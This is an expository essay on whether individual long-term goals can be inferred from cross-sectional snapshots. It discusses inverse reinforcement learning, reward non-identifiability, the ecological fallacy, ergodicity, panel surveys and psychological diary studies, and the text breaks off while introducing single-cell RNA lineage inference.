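# Can individual long-horizon goals be recovered from cross-sectional snapshots of many people?

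## The question and the kinds of data behind it

People often act for results that come months or years later. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers try to infer the goals behind such actions, but they seldom have data on the same person over a long period. A typical data set holds one survey answer, one trip or a few minutes of clicks from each of many people. It is far from obvious that an analyst can pool these records and learn what any particular person wants in the long run.

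Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe the difficulty in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's preferences from its actions, and what goes wrong with it under model mis-specification, when the true description of the agent is not among the descriptions the analyst allows for. Long-term plans are one of their trouble spots. A student who studies every night to do well on a test takes a long series of actions that she dislikes at the time, and the thing that explains them comes at the end. To infer such a plan, an analyst would like to watch one person for long enough to see it unfold. What researchers have in bulk is short snapshots of many people, because internet services log their users' actions anyway and hardly anyone keeps a full record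 of a single life, offline hours included. (Even a platform with years of data on each user may log the course reading and miss the exam.)

People in a snapshot may be doing different things because they have different plans or because they have reached different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that demographic details will always be enough to distinguish these two explanations.

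Rohin Shah, who introduces the post as part of a Forum series on value learning, notes that the worry about short-term data would go away if one had "the entire human policy". A policy is a rule that specifies what a person would do in every situation they could be in. A snapshot supplies one entry from each of many people's policies. Shah is right that the complete policy would solve the shortage of data, but it would still leave some doubt about the person's aims, as a small example will show.

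### Snapshots, panels and identification

A trace is the recorded sequence of one person's situations and actions, and it may be only one observation long. A cross-section, or snapshot, records many people once each, at the same moment. A repeated cross-section adds later samples of different people, or of people whose earlier records can't be linked to their new ones. A panel follows the same people over time. Hsiao (2007), in *Panel data analysis*, treats a cross-section as a panel with a single date, which shows that it lacks repeated observations of each person.

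Panels cost more to collect than cross-sections. *Marginal Models* (2023) lists attrition among their problems, along with the slow drift of a fixed sample away from the current population. One of the best-known panels, the University of Michigan's Panel Study of Income Dynamics, began in 1968 with about 6,000 families.

Repeated cross-sections give only the marginal distribution at each date, meaning the share of the population that did this or that. A panel costs more, but it also gives the joint distribution, which shows how people's behaviour at one date relates to their own behaviour at another.

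A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. This definition sets sampling error aside, so if snapshots do not identify a quantity, collecting more of them will not determine its value.

### A student's evening

Suppose a student has one free evening before an exam and can either study or rest. Studying lowers her comfort by 1 unit and leads to a pass, which is worth 3 to her the next day. Resting doesn't affect her comfort and leads to a fail, worth 0. She multiplies the value of a reward that comes a day later by 0.9, her discount factor. Studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to her and resting is worth 0, so she studies.

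The numbers −1, 3 and 0 make up her reward function, which describes what she values in each situation and action. IRL infers these numbers from the observed choice, given an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Here, more than one set of numbers fits the choice. Another student who cares nothing for the exam but enjoys studying, at 1.7 units an evening, would behave in exactly the same way. This holds even if both students sometimes choose at random, because in the standard models the odds of one action over another depend only on the difference between the two actions' long-run values, which is 1.7 for both students.

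The example is a special case of a general result in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any function h that assigns a number to each situation, the best policy stays the same if we add the discounted expected value of h in the next situation to the reward and subtract the value of h in the present one. In the student's case, h is 3 at the pass and 0 elsewhere, and this moves the value of the exam back to the evening before. So even a fully known policy fits many reward functions, and Shah's qualification does not cover this ambiguity.

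If the school announces that everyone will pass, the student who wanted the pass stops studying and the student who enjoys studying carries on. Rawat and Rust make the same point about rewards in general: rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. They also cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, but most behavioural records don't include such observations.

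Pooling brings in a further problem. In its Bayesian form, IRL scores each candidate reward function R by

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

where each s is a situation and each a is the action someone took in it. When the analyst fits one R to a whole crowd, nothing in this product depends on who took which action. One could shuffle the situation-action pairs among the people at random and get the same answer. The R that comes out belongs to a composite agent, the single imaginary decision-maker whose aims best fit the pooled data. It may or may not resemble anybody.

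### Four things one might want to know

Much confusion about pooled data comes from conflating four different targets. The first is the population average, such as the mean value that students place on passing, which is a reasonable target when planning for the whole group. The second is the distribution of aims, such as how many students value the pass at 3 and how many at 0. If half the students hold each value, the average is 1.5, which matches no student's aim.

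Sometimes the target is a process or aim that everyone shares. Perhaps all students prefer passing to failing, for example. Pooling works best here, since each person's fragment is evidence about the same thing. The last target is the aim of one particular person, such as a single student. An aim that really is shared applies to her directly, while a distribution of aims across students gives only the probability that she has a particular one.

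Hsiao writes that data on others can improve the prediction of one individual if people behave alike once certain variables are held fixed, but that policy evaluation based on a "representative agent" may be grossly misleading if they differ. Which case applies depends on whether people are alike in the relevant respect, and that is hard to determine from a single cross-section.

### Half the population studies

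Suppose that half of a population studies on any given day. The same half might study every day while the other half never does, or everyone might study every other day, with half of them starting a day later. In the first case people have different plans, and in the second they are at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans had these two readings of a snapshot in mind. Daily snapshots show 50% either way, however many days they cover, but records that link each person's behavior across two days distinguish the two cases.

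| | Both days | Monday only | Tuesday only | Neither day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same half always studies | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone alternates | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone tosses a coin each day | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last row comes from a real dispute. Yoram Ben-Porath observed in 1973 that if half of all married women are in paid work in a given year, each woman might have an even chance of working in any given year, or half might always work and half never. Heckman and Willis (1975), in *A Beta-Logistic Model for the Analysis of Sequential Labor Force Participation*, explain why the difference matters for long-run plans. In the first case, a woman can expect to spend half her married life out of work, with an average job lasting about two years, so she has little reason to invest in a career. In the second, the women who work have the same reason to invest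 as men do.

They then looked at linked records of 1,583 married women from the Michigan panel. In 1967, 41% worked. If every woman had the same 41% chance of working each year, regardless of whether she had worked the year before, 16.8% would have worked in both 1967 and 1968. In fact, 35% did. Of the women who worked in 1967, 86% worked the next year, compared with 15% of those who had not. A model fitted to these records put most women's chances of working near zero or near one, and few women fit the pattern a snapshot would suggest, which is working about four years in ten.

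Observing the same people at two dates is not enough to tell whether their past choices affect their present ones, though. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, pictures each person as drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means that she works. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures that never change, which represents heterogeneity, or lasting differences between people. In another, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds more red balls. This represents state dependence, where a person's own past changes her present choices, for example through habit or acquired skill. Both versions produce people who keep doing what they did before, and telling them apart takes longer individual histories. Heckman fitted a model that allowed for both and found evidence of both among women past the childbearing years. He also found that methods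 that handle the differences between people badly greatly exaggerate the effect of past work.

One student may study daily because she always wanted the degree, while another does so because she fell into the habit in her first week. Their long-term aims may have little in common.

### A two-point rise in the polls

The other standard illustration uses election polls. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Hillary Clinton gives a speech and gains two points in polls that sample different people each time. The gain could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% switched to her and 4% switched away.

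The full range is much wider. Suppose support for a candidate rises from 45% to 47%. Anyone who switched to her must come from the 55% who did not support her before and belong to the 47% who do now, so at most 47% can have switched. At least 2% must have, because support grew by two points. These are the classical Fréchet bounds, which *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (2026) states in general form: if a share μ of people is in one category before and a share ν is in another after, the share who moved from the first to the second lies between max{0, μ + ν − 1} and min{μ, ν}. Here μ = 0.55 and ν = 0.47. The two polls fit every value in this range equally well, including 47%, which would mean that all the original supporters had left and been replaced.

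Extra assumptions can narrow such a range. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) addresses the same gap in consumer choice, where a sufficiently rich panel identifies the probability of moving from one option to another but repeated cross-sections only bound it. The paper adds inequalities implied by utility maximisation and reports that, in an application to labour supply, little uncertainty remained about its welfare measures. *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) finds that incomplete records can sometimes tighten the bounds even when both outcomes are never observed for the same person. Both results concern shares of a population, so they do not identify which voters moved.

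Panels can show how much individual movement lies behind a small net change. The margin in the American popular vote shifted by roughly 6 points between 2020 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024* uses a panel of about 9,000 eligible adults, with official records of whether they voted. Nearly a quarter of the eligible public did something different in 2024 than in 2020. Of Joe Biden's 2020 voters, 5% switched to Donald Trump and 15% did not vote. Of Trump's 2020 voters, 3% switched to Kamala Harris and 11% did not vote.

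Successive snapshots can also suggest a large change when few individuals have changed. After the first presidential debate of 2012, polls appeared to show a large swing from Barack Obama to Mitt Romney. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, used a panel of Xbox users, 83,283 of whom had answered at least once before the debate. About 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama. Most of the apparent swing arose because Democrats became less willing to answer surveys for a couple of weeks. Adjusting for demographics alone gave a six-point fall in Obama's support. Also adjusting for party, ideology and past vote reduced the fall to between two and three points.

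This undermines even the lower bound in the worked example. The claim that at least 2% must have moved assumes both polls represent the same population. If the mix of respondents changed, nobody may have switched, as YouGov wrote of a similar swing during the 2016 campaign.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans raise a second concern, which would remain even with a perfect record of one person's actions. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal and the right route to it scores 100%. But if that second model wrongly predicts that she will rest for two days along the way, it scores 98%, which is lower than the model that is wrong about what she cares about.

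In the example of the student's evening, two reward functions predicted exactly the same behaviour, whereas here the predictions differ on one day in a hundred. But an analyst who selects models by overall accuracy gives that day no more weight than any other. The longer the plan, the smaller the share of actions that bear on its purpose. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that it might help to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focus on getting those right.

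Snapshots make long-horizon goals even harder to recover. If many people follow the same 100-day plan and an analyst observes each person on a random day, 99% will be doing dull work and 1% will be receiving the reward. Without links between records, that 1% looks like a small group with different tastes.

The mistake shows up when a shortcut to the goal appears. The enjoyment model predicts that she will continue the boring task, but she drops it. Steinhardt and Evans think that testing a model in new circumstances is still not enough to confirm the goal. They describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of circumstances.

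Following one person closely doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In a simulation in the same post, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. An analyst who assumes she makes the best choice each day, apart from random noise, becomes very confident after six days that she does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate returns to about where it started, because that model can explain the whole sequence only as noise. An analyst whose model allows for procrastination never becomes confident in the wrong conclusion. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later gave formal support to the concern about wrong models, concluding that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

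Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the 99-day example may be too simple, because real people do not perform a uniform "boring task". A student who wants to pass works through past papers and skips chapters that are not on the syllabus, while someone who reads for pleasure does neither. A model with the right goal would predict these details better, and a finer measure than plain accuracy would give it a higher score. The usual measure is the log-score, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened.

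Suppose the enjoyment model gives dull work a 99% chance every day, including day 100, when she does something else. Its log-score is about −5.6, mostly because of day 100. Suppose the goal model predicts the change on day 100 but underestimates her diligence, so that it gives what she actually does a 90% chance each day. It scores about −10.5, which is worse. If it also gave the details of each day's work 1.1 times the probability that the enjoyment model gave them, it would gain about 9.4 over the 99 days and win easily. So the objection can succeed, provided that the details are in the record and the model gets them right.

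Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that a model with the right structure should predict better, but they answer with a case in which it didn't. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so a language model built on parse trees should predict the next word better than an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few words. For years the n-gram models had better log-scores, because the tree structure made a difference only in rare sentences. The example is now dated, since today's large language models track long-range structure far better than n-gram models did, and they learned to do so by predicting words, without built-in parse trees. But they learned from long stretches of connected text, and a snapshot with one action from each person contains almost none of the detail on which the objection depends.

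## Census tables and daily diaries: when group patterns fail to describe a person

Analysts who can't link records to individuals often have totals for groups, such as the share of people in each town who take evening classes and the share who want to change careers. Statisticians call drawing conclusions about individuals from comparisons between towns the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" means that the data describe areas. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The sociologist W. S. Robinson published the best-known demonstration in 1950.

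### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson used 1930 US census counts for 97 million people aged ten and over to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth. He calculated each correlation across individuals, then across the 48 states using the percentages in each state, and then across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

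| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), so being an immigrant and being illiterate were positively correlated across individuals. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

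Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. They put the correct state correlation for foreign birth at −0.46, so the reversal still holds.

Robinson criticized a large body of research on voting, crime and birth rates that relied on correlations across areas. He thought the researchers cared about individuals and used areas only because they had no individual data. He concluded that correlations across areas can't substitute for correlations across individuals.

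### How a relation changes sign

The reversal follows from a piece of algebra. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it has the same sign as their correlation. A person's deviation from the national mean is the sum of two parts: her deviation from her state's mean, and her state's deviation from the national mean. If we multiply out these sums for both quantities and average over everyone, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a state's own mean average to zero within that state. What remains is

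total covariance = covariance between state means + average covariance within states

where larger states count for more in both terms. Suppose there are two states with 1,000 people each.

| | Immigrants | of whom illiterate | Natives | of whom illiterate | Illiterate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 12 (2%) | 5.2% |
| State B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 108 (12%) | 12.8% |
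| Both | 500 | 60 (12%) | 1,500 | 120 (8%) | 9.0% |

State A is 15 points above the average share of immigrants and 3.8 points below the average illiteracy rate. State B is 15 points below and 3.8 points above. The covariance between the states is therefore −0.15 × 0.038 = −0.0057. Within state A, 4% of people are both immigrant and illiterate, whereas we would expect 0.4 × 5.2% = 2.08% if the two were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.0192. The same calculation for state B gives 0.0072, and the average within-state covariance is 0.0132. The total covariance is 0.0132 − 0.0057 = 0.0075, so immigrants are more often illiterate overall, as the bottom row shows. An analyst who has only the state percentages can calculate only the between-state covariance of −0.0057.

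The arithmetic is the same if the columns record an action and a goal. Suppose the "immigrants" are people who take evening classes and the "illiterate" are people who want to change careers. In both towns, people who take classes are eight percentage points more likely to want a new career. But the town with more evening students has fewer people who want a new career, perhaps because it is richer and has better colleges and jobs. Someone who compared only the towns would wrongly conclude that people who take evening classes are less likely to want a new career.

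Robinson derived an equation of this kind for correlations. It also accounts for the race figures, where the correlation keeps the same sign but grows from 0.2 between individuals to 0.9 between areas. The individual correlation is low because most people of either race could read, so knowing someone's race was a poor guide to whether that person could. Percentages for whole areas average out most of this individual variation. If illiteracy had depended on race alone, at the same two rates everywhere, the areas would have fallen on a straight line with a correlation of 1, while the individual correlation would still have been around 0.2. A high correlation between areas therefore doesn't imply a strong relation between individuals. The correlation between areas also tends to rise with their size.

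### What group totals can still tell an analyst

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that group totals at least set limits on the possible rates. New England had 6,702,000 people in Robinson's table, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The number who were both could be anything from zero to 76,000, so the Black illiteracy rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, but the totals confine the white rate to a narrow range. If every Black resident was illiterate, 168,000 white residents were too, and if none was, 244,000 white residents were. The white rate was therefore between 2.5% and 3.7%, and the full counts put it at 3.6%.

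These are the same bounds that applied to voters who switch between two polls. They are tight when one group makes up nearly the whole area, or when nearly everyone in the area behaves alike. If 98% of a town's residents want to own a home, most of any sizeable group there must want to as well. But the bounds can be loose for small groups, which are often the ones an analyst wants to know about.

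Getting a single number instead of a range takes an assumption. Leo Goodman, writing in the 1950s, started from an identity. If a share x of an area is Black, then

illiteracy rate = x × (Black rate) + (1 − x) × (white rate)

The constancy assumption is that the Black rate is the same in every area, and so is the white rate. All areas then lie on a straight line, and we can fit that line and extend it to x = 0 and x = 1 to read off the two rates. The method also works if the rates vary between areas, provided the variation is unrelated to x.

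The assumption is badly wrong in the two invented states, where Goodman's line gives an illiteracy rate of 15.3% for natives and −10% for immigrants. Because a rate cannot be negative, an analyst who gets this result knows that something has failed.

Real data may contain no such warning. Robinson printed full counts for the New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific divisions. Subtracting them from the national totals gives combined figures for the other five divisions, which include the whole South. The first block of divisions was 3.2% Black and 2.7% illiterate, and the second was 17.9% Black and 5.8% illiterate. The table below shows what one could conclude from those four percentages and the sizes of the two blocks, with the truth in the last row.

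| Method | Black illiteracy | White illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan and Davis bounds | 0% to 42.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Goodman's regression | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| Neighbourhood model | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Full census counts | 16.3% | 2.7% |

The neighbourhood model, a rival to Goodman's, assumes that people in the same area are equally likely to be illiterate whatever their race, so that any national difference between the races comes from where they live. Both models reproduce the totals exactly and give believable numbers, but neither is right, and their estimates of Black illiteracy differ by a factor of more than four.

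Goodman's regression fails here because the Black illiteracy rate was 4.1% in the first block and 19.2% in the second, while the white rate was close to 3% in both. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, help explain the difference. They reanalysed the census with a model that included both individuals and states, and found that state laws segregating education had a strong effect on illiteracy, most of all among Black people. Alongside the ecological fallacy, they warn of an "individualistic fallacy", in which an analyst studies individuals but leaves out the conditions they live under. A method for inferring aims that treats schooling as a choice could use good individual records and still conclude that Black Southerners in 1930 cared less about learning to read, when the state had denied many of them a decent school.

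Choosing between the models is especially hard with only two blocks, because a line can always be drawn through two points. An analyst with data on many areas, and other facts about each one, can do better. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues against the usual view that data cannot distinguish Goodman's model from the neighbourhood model, and proposes tests based on a more general regression. Steel, Tranmer and Holt adjust the regression using auxiliary variables that describe how the areas differ, in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*. This helps to the extent that those variables capture why the rates vary.

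The best-known attempt to go further is Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, which combines the two older ideas. King's method computes the bounds for each area, then assumes that the areas' pairs of rates are drawn from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. Areas with narrow bounds can then inform the estimates for areas with wide ones, and no estimate can be negative. In its basic form, the method still assumes that the rates are unrelated to an area's make-up.

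Critics challenged that assumption. Wendy Tam Cho argued in 1998 that the estimates can be badly biased when it fails, much as Goodman's are. In the same year, David Freedman and colleagues tested the method on data with known answers and reported that it could produce errors that its diagnostic checks didn't reliably detect. King disputed their tests. The bounds were a real gain, and nobody seriously objects to them. The problem is with estimates within the bounds, which depend on the assumption because the data can't narrow them further.

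Group and individual slopes agree when knowing a person's area doesn't help predict the outcome once we know the person's own characteristics. In the table of two states, immigrants would need the same illiteracy rate in A as in B, and so would natives. Randomly assigning people to groups would achieve this, apart from chance variation, but people choose where to live, often for reasons connected with what they want. Correlations are even harder to match. Robinson showed that the group and individual correlations can be equal only if the average correlation within areas is at least as high as the correlation in the whole population, and he thought the available evidence was against that ever happening.

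### From one date to one life

Collecting data on individuals addresses Robinson's problem, but surveying each person once still only allows comparisons between people. Learning a person's aims usually requires knowing what that person does when their circumstances change.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within subgroups weakens or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

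The covariance split from the census example applies again, with people in place of states and occasions in place of residents. Suppose a novice makes 6 errors a page at 30 words a minute and 8 errors at 40, while an expert makes 1 error at 80 words a minute and 3 at 90. The novice's averages are 25 words a minute below the overall mean and 2.5 errors above it, and the expert's are equally far from the mean in the opposite directions, so the covariance between typists is −62.5. Within each typist it is +5. A survey that observes many such typists once each, at one speed or the other, gives only the sum, −57.5, and one observation per person is not enough to separate the two parts.

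Speed and accuracy behave like this in many laboratory tasks. This matters for recovering goals because the way a person trades one for the other shows what they care about. If a typist slows down for a job application but rushes through her own notes, the change from her usual speed is evidence that mistakes matter to her in the application. An analyst with only the snapshot knows that slower typists make more errors, and might take her slowing down as a sign of carelessness.

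### Molenaar's two conditions

The psychologist Peter Molenaar set out when results about differences between people also apply to variation within one person. Ergodicity is the condition under which statistics across people at one time equal statistics of one person over time. It has two requirements. The first is homogeneity, which means that each person's behaviour must obey "exactly the same dynamical laws" (Molenaar, quoted in Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021, *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*). The second is stationarity, which means that the statistics of each person's behaviour, such as its average and how each day depends on the last, stay constant over time.

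Heino and colleagues describe a spreadsheet with 100 people in the rows and 100 occasions in the columns. In an ergodic process, any column has the same average and other statistics as any row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everybody would smoke for 20% of their life. This is plainly false for smoking, and the condition probably holds for few long-term pursuits.

Stationarity is a particular problem for goals. The person with the 100-day plan behaves differently on the last day, and probably differently again afterwards. Her behaviour could be stationary only if she kept starting similar plans and we watched her for long enough to average over many of them. Trips to the gym or the supermarket repeat in this way, but people usually qualify as a doctor only once.

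Even under full ergodicity, a snapshot lacks some information about individuals. In one population, everyone tosses a coin each day to decide whether to study. In another, everyone has a 10% chance each day of switching from what they did the day before. Both populations meet Molenaar's two conditions and look the same in a snapshot, but an average run of study lasts two days in the first and ten in the second. Ergodicity lets an analyst apply a group statistic to a person, but the average length of a run can't be calculated from a snapshot.

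### Six sets of diaries

Fisher and colleagues tested how far real data depart from the ideal, using six existing data sets with many measurements per person. In one, 43 people with an anxiety or depressive disorder and 35 healthy people rated their feelings from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days. Another contained heart recordings from 69 people, with an average of 925 observations each. In a third, people with personality disorders filled in a daily survey for 100 days. In two more, participants were prompted about ten times a day for six days. The last was a Dutch diary study in which volunteers from the general public reported three times a day for a month.

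The design closely follows the spreadsheet picture. The researchers took one measurement from each person to make a cross-section, another from each to make a second, and so on. In the first data set this produced 78 cross-sections of 78 people, which they compared with the 78 individual records. Since the cross-sections and the individual records contain the same numbers, differences in who took part can't explain the results.

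For the 78 people who rated their feelings, the correlations came out as follows.

| | Average across people | Average within a person | Spread across the cross-sections | Spread across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

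The spreads are standard deviations. People who are more depressed than others also tend to worry more than others, and this relation is much stronger than the one between a person's own low moods and her own worrying. Individuals also differ widely. If everyone had the same true correlation of 0.47 between low mood and loss of pleasure, estimates based on 130 independent reports per person would still vary by chance, with a spread of about 0.07. The observed spread is 0.23. Reports made a few hours apart are not independent, which could inflate the spread, but it was still 0.22 after Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one report to the next.

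The last row of the table bears on motives. Clinicians usually think that people avoid things because doing so brings short-term relief from fear. Consistent with this, every cross-section showed a positive correlation between fear and avoidance. But within individuals, according to Lundh (2023) in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, one subgroup showed no correlation and a few people had a negative one, so they seemed more likely to approach things when afraid. Relief from fear therefore seems a poor guess at why the people in these two groups avoided activities.

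The other data sets had similar spreads. For the correlation between good and bad moods, the spread across individuals was two to four times the spread across cross-sections, in both the Dutch volunteers and the patients. The average correlations across people and within a person were sometimes close. For heart rate and its rise and fall with breathing, they were −0.39 and −0.35, though the within-person figure weakened to −0.18 once the carry-over was removed.

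Two of the paper's other results deserve less weight than its correlations. It reports that the means of 14 out of 15 variables were about the same for groups and individuals. Arithmetic almost guarantees this, because the average of the row averages in a full spreadsheet equals the average of the column averages. Ergodicity would require each person's own mean to match the group's. The paper also reports that single variables varied up to 13 times more within individuals than between them. For depressed mood, the figures are 22.0 and 2.8 on the 100-point scale. But the paper seems to be comparing individual reports with group averages, which would produce a large ratio even if everyone were alike. Averaging 78 independent values divides the spread by nearly nine, so 2.8 is roughly the spread one would expect for averages of 78 people.

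The same mismatch appears in the categories psychologists use to describe people. The Big Five personality traits come from studies of how people differ from one another. Lundh describes a study in which Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell gave individuals a Big Five questionnaire many times and analysed each person separately. Some people's answers varied along two dimensions, others along three or four, and the dimensions themselves differed from person to person. A scale that ranks people by ambition may therefore poorly describe how one person's ambitions rise and fall.

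### Opposite signs in the brain

Most of the diary correlations differed in size but kept the same sign. A larger study, *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), found some that reversed sign. It used brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents performing a stop-signal task. Participants pressed a button as fast as they could when an arrow appeared, except on the one trial in six when a second signal meant they should hold back.

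The researchers estimated how long each participant took to cancel a response, both on average and trial by trial. Participants who were quick to stop showed more activity than others across much of the brain when they stopped successfully. But within a given participant, activity in frontal and parietal regions was higher on the trials where stopping was slow. A second measure, how long people deliberately waited in case a stop signal came, showed the opposite pattern, with longer waits going with more activity across people and less activity within a person.

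Averaging the within-person results hid a further split. In 1,936 participants, the expectation of a stop signal grew as more trials passed without one, which is a sensible way to play. In the other 2,487, it shrank. In half of the brain networks, the relation between activity and stopping time had opposite signs in these two groups. The usual advice to study people over time instead of comparing them with each other is good, but it doesn't help much if the analyst then averages everybody into a single within-person pattern, which is another composite agent.

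The effects are small (the published brain maps start at correlations of 0.05), and the trial-by-trial stopping times are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can directly observe how long it takes to cancel a movement. However, ordinary reaction times, which need no model, also had opposite relations with activity in several brain areas. The sample is also large enough that even these small effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

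### How much can the analyst rescue?

*Statistics is not measurement* argues that because psychological processes are not ergodic, differences between individuals are uninformative about variation within them. This conclusion is drastic, but it has some merit. The between-person and within-person parts of the covariance can take any values independently of each other, so neither can be inferred from the other without further assumptions. *What ergodicity means for you* constructs simulated examples in which within-person processes are unrelated to the differences between people.

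But further assumptions are sometimes reasonable. In their 2019 letter *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried reply to Fisher's paper by arguing that ergodicity is a matter of degree. Group results can carry over to individuals, they say, once the analyst has controlled for how people differ and how they change. They call this "conditional equivalence".

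The typists show that this can work. Suppose a survey records each typist's level of training as well as her speed and errors. Among the novices, those who happened to be typing at 40 words a minute made 8 errors and those at 30 made 6. Comparing them gives the right sign and size from one observation per person, because the novices in this example are all alike. If they differed in talent, the more gifted ones would again be both faster and more accurate, and the problem would return on a smaller scale. The analyst cannot tell from a snapshot whether this has happened. With two or more observations of each typist, the analyst can subtract each typist's average from her observations, which removes every lasting difference between typists, including those nobody measured.

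It is harder to see how the method would work for goals. A survey can ask about a typist's training, but when an analyst is trying to infer people's goals, one of the main differences between people is the unknown itself. Adolf and Fried note that statistical models can also allow for unobserved differences, but such models generally need repeated measurements, which a snapshot lacks. That leaves the analyst to control for things like age, occupation and stated intentions, and hope that people who match on these want roughly the same things. Steinhardt and Evans doubted that demographic details would be enough, and the diaries give some support to that doubt, since people who shared a diagnosis still differed a great deal.

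Their other suggestion is randomisation. If chance decides who gets a treatment, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including their aims. Suppose a school guarantees a pass to a randomly chosen half of its students. Of these, 60% stop studying, compared with 20% of the rest. The guarantee clearly changed what many students did, which is good evidence that many were studying for the pass. But each student is in only one of the two groups, so the Duncan and Davis bounds apply again. The share of students who would stop with the guarantee but carry on without it lies somewhere between 40% and 60%. This is useful information about the distribution of aims, but it doesn't identify the students concerned. Adolf and Fried say that such effects hold within "(the average) person", and only if they are stable over time.

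An average may not even describe most people. In group studies, mood disorders are associated with higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. But Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, cite a study that followed 30 individuals and found that the relation between mood and cortisol differed greatly between them. They distinguish what is true on average from what is true in general, meaning for the majority. Establishing that a goal is general therefore requires studying many people separately.

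The argument for conditioning is perhaps strongest when the problem is change over time. Students revise more as an exam approaches, so their behaviour isn't stationary. If the record includes each student's exam date, the analyst can sort students by the number of days left. A single day's snapshot then contains students at every stage of revision, and it may give a fair picture of how revision usually unfolds. This works only if the students' revision follows much the same pattern and the analyst has the exam dates or some other way to put students in order.

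## Snapshots of cells: when unlinked observations reveal a shared direction

Biologists who study how cells develop have a problem much like the one with the revising students, but without the exam dates. To find out which genes a cell is using, they usually break it open and sequence its RNA, the working copies it makes of its active genes. This kills the cell, so they can't measure it again. A researcher studying how a stem cell becomes a white blood cell therefore has data from thousands of cells at different stages, each measured once.

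There are a few exceptions. Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and Rainer (2022), in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*, describe a way to draw RNA out of a cell without killing it. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A genetically encoded device for transcriptome storage in mammalian cells*, engineered cells that store a sample of their own RNA for more than seven days. But most methods still destroy the cell and produce cross-sectional data, according to the review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*.

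The usual response is to order the cells by similarity. If cell B's gene activity lies between that of A and C, B probably represents a stage between them. *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics* (Wagner and Klein, 2020) reviews many algorithms that do this and recommends treating the resulting histories as hypotheses.

### What a snapshot leaves open

In 2018, Caleb Weinreb, Allon Klein and colleagues worked out what snapshots of cells can't determine. Weinreb and Klein summarise the approach in a pair of talks, *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing*. It starts from population balance, the principle that the number of cells in a given state changes only when cells move in or out of that state, divide or die.

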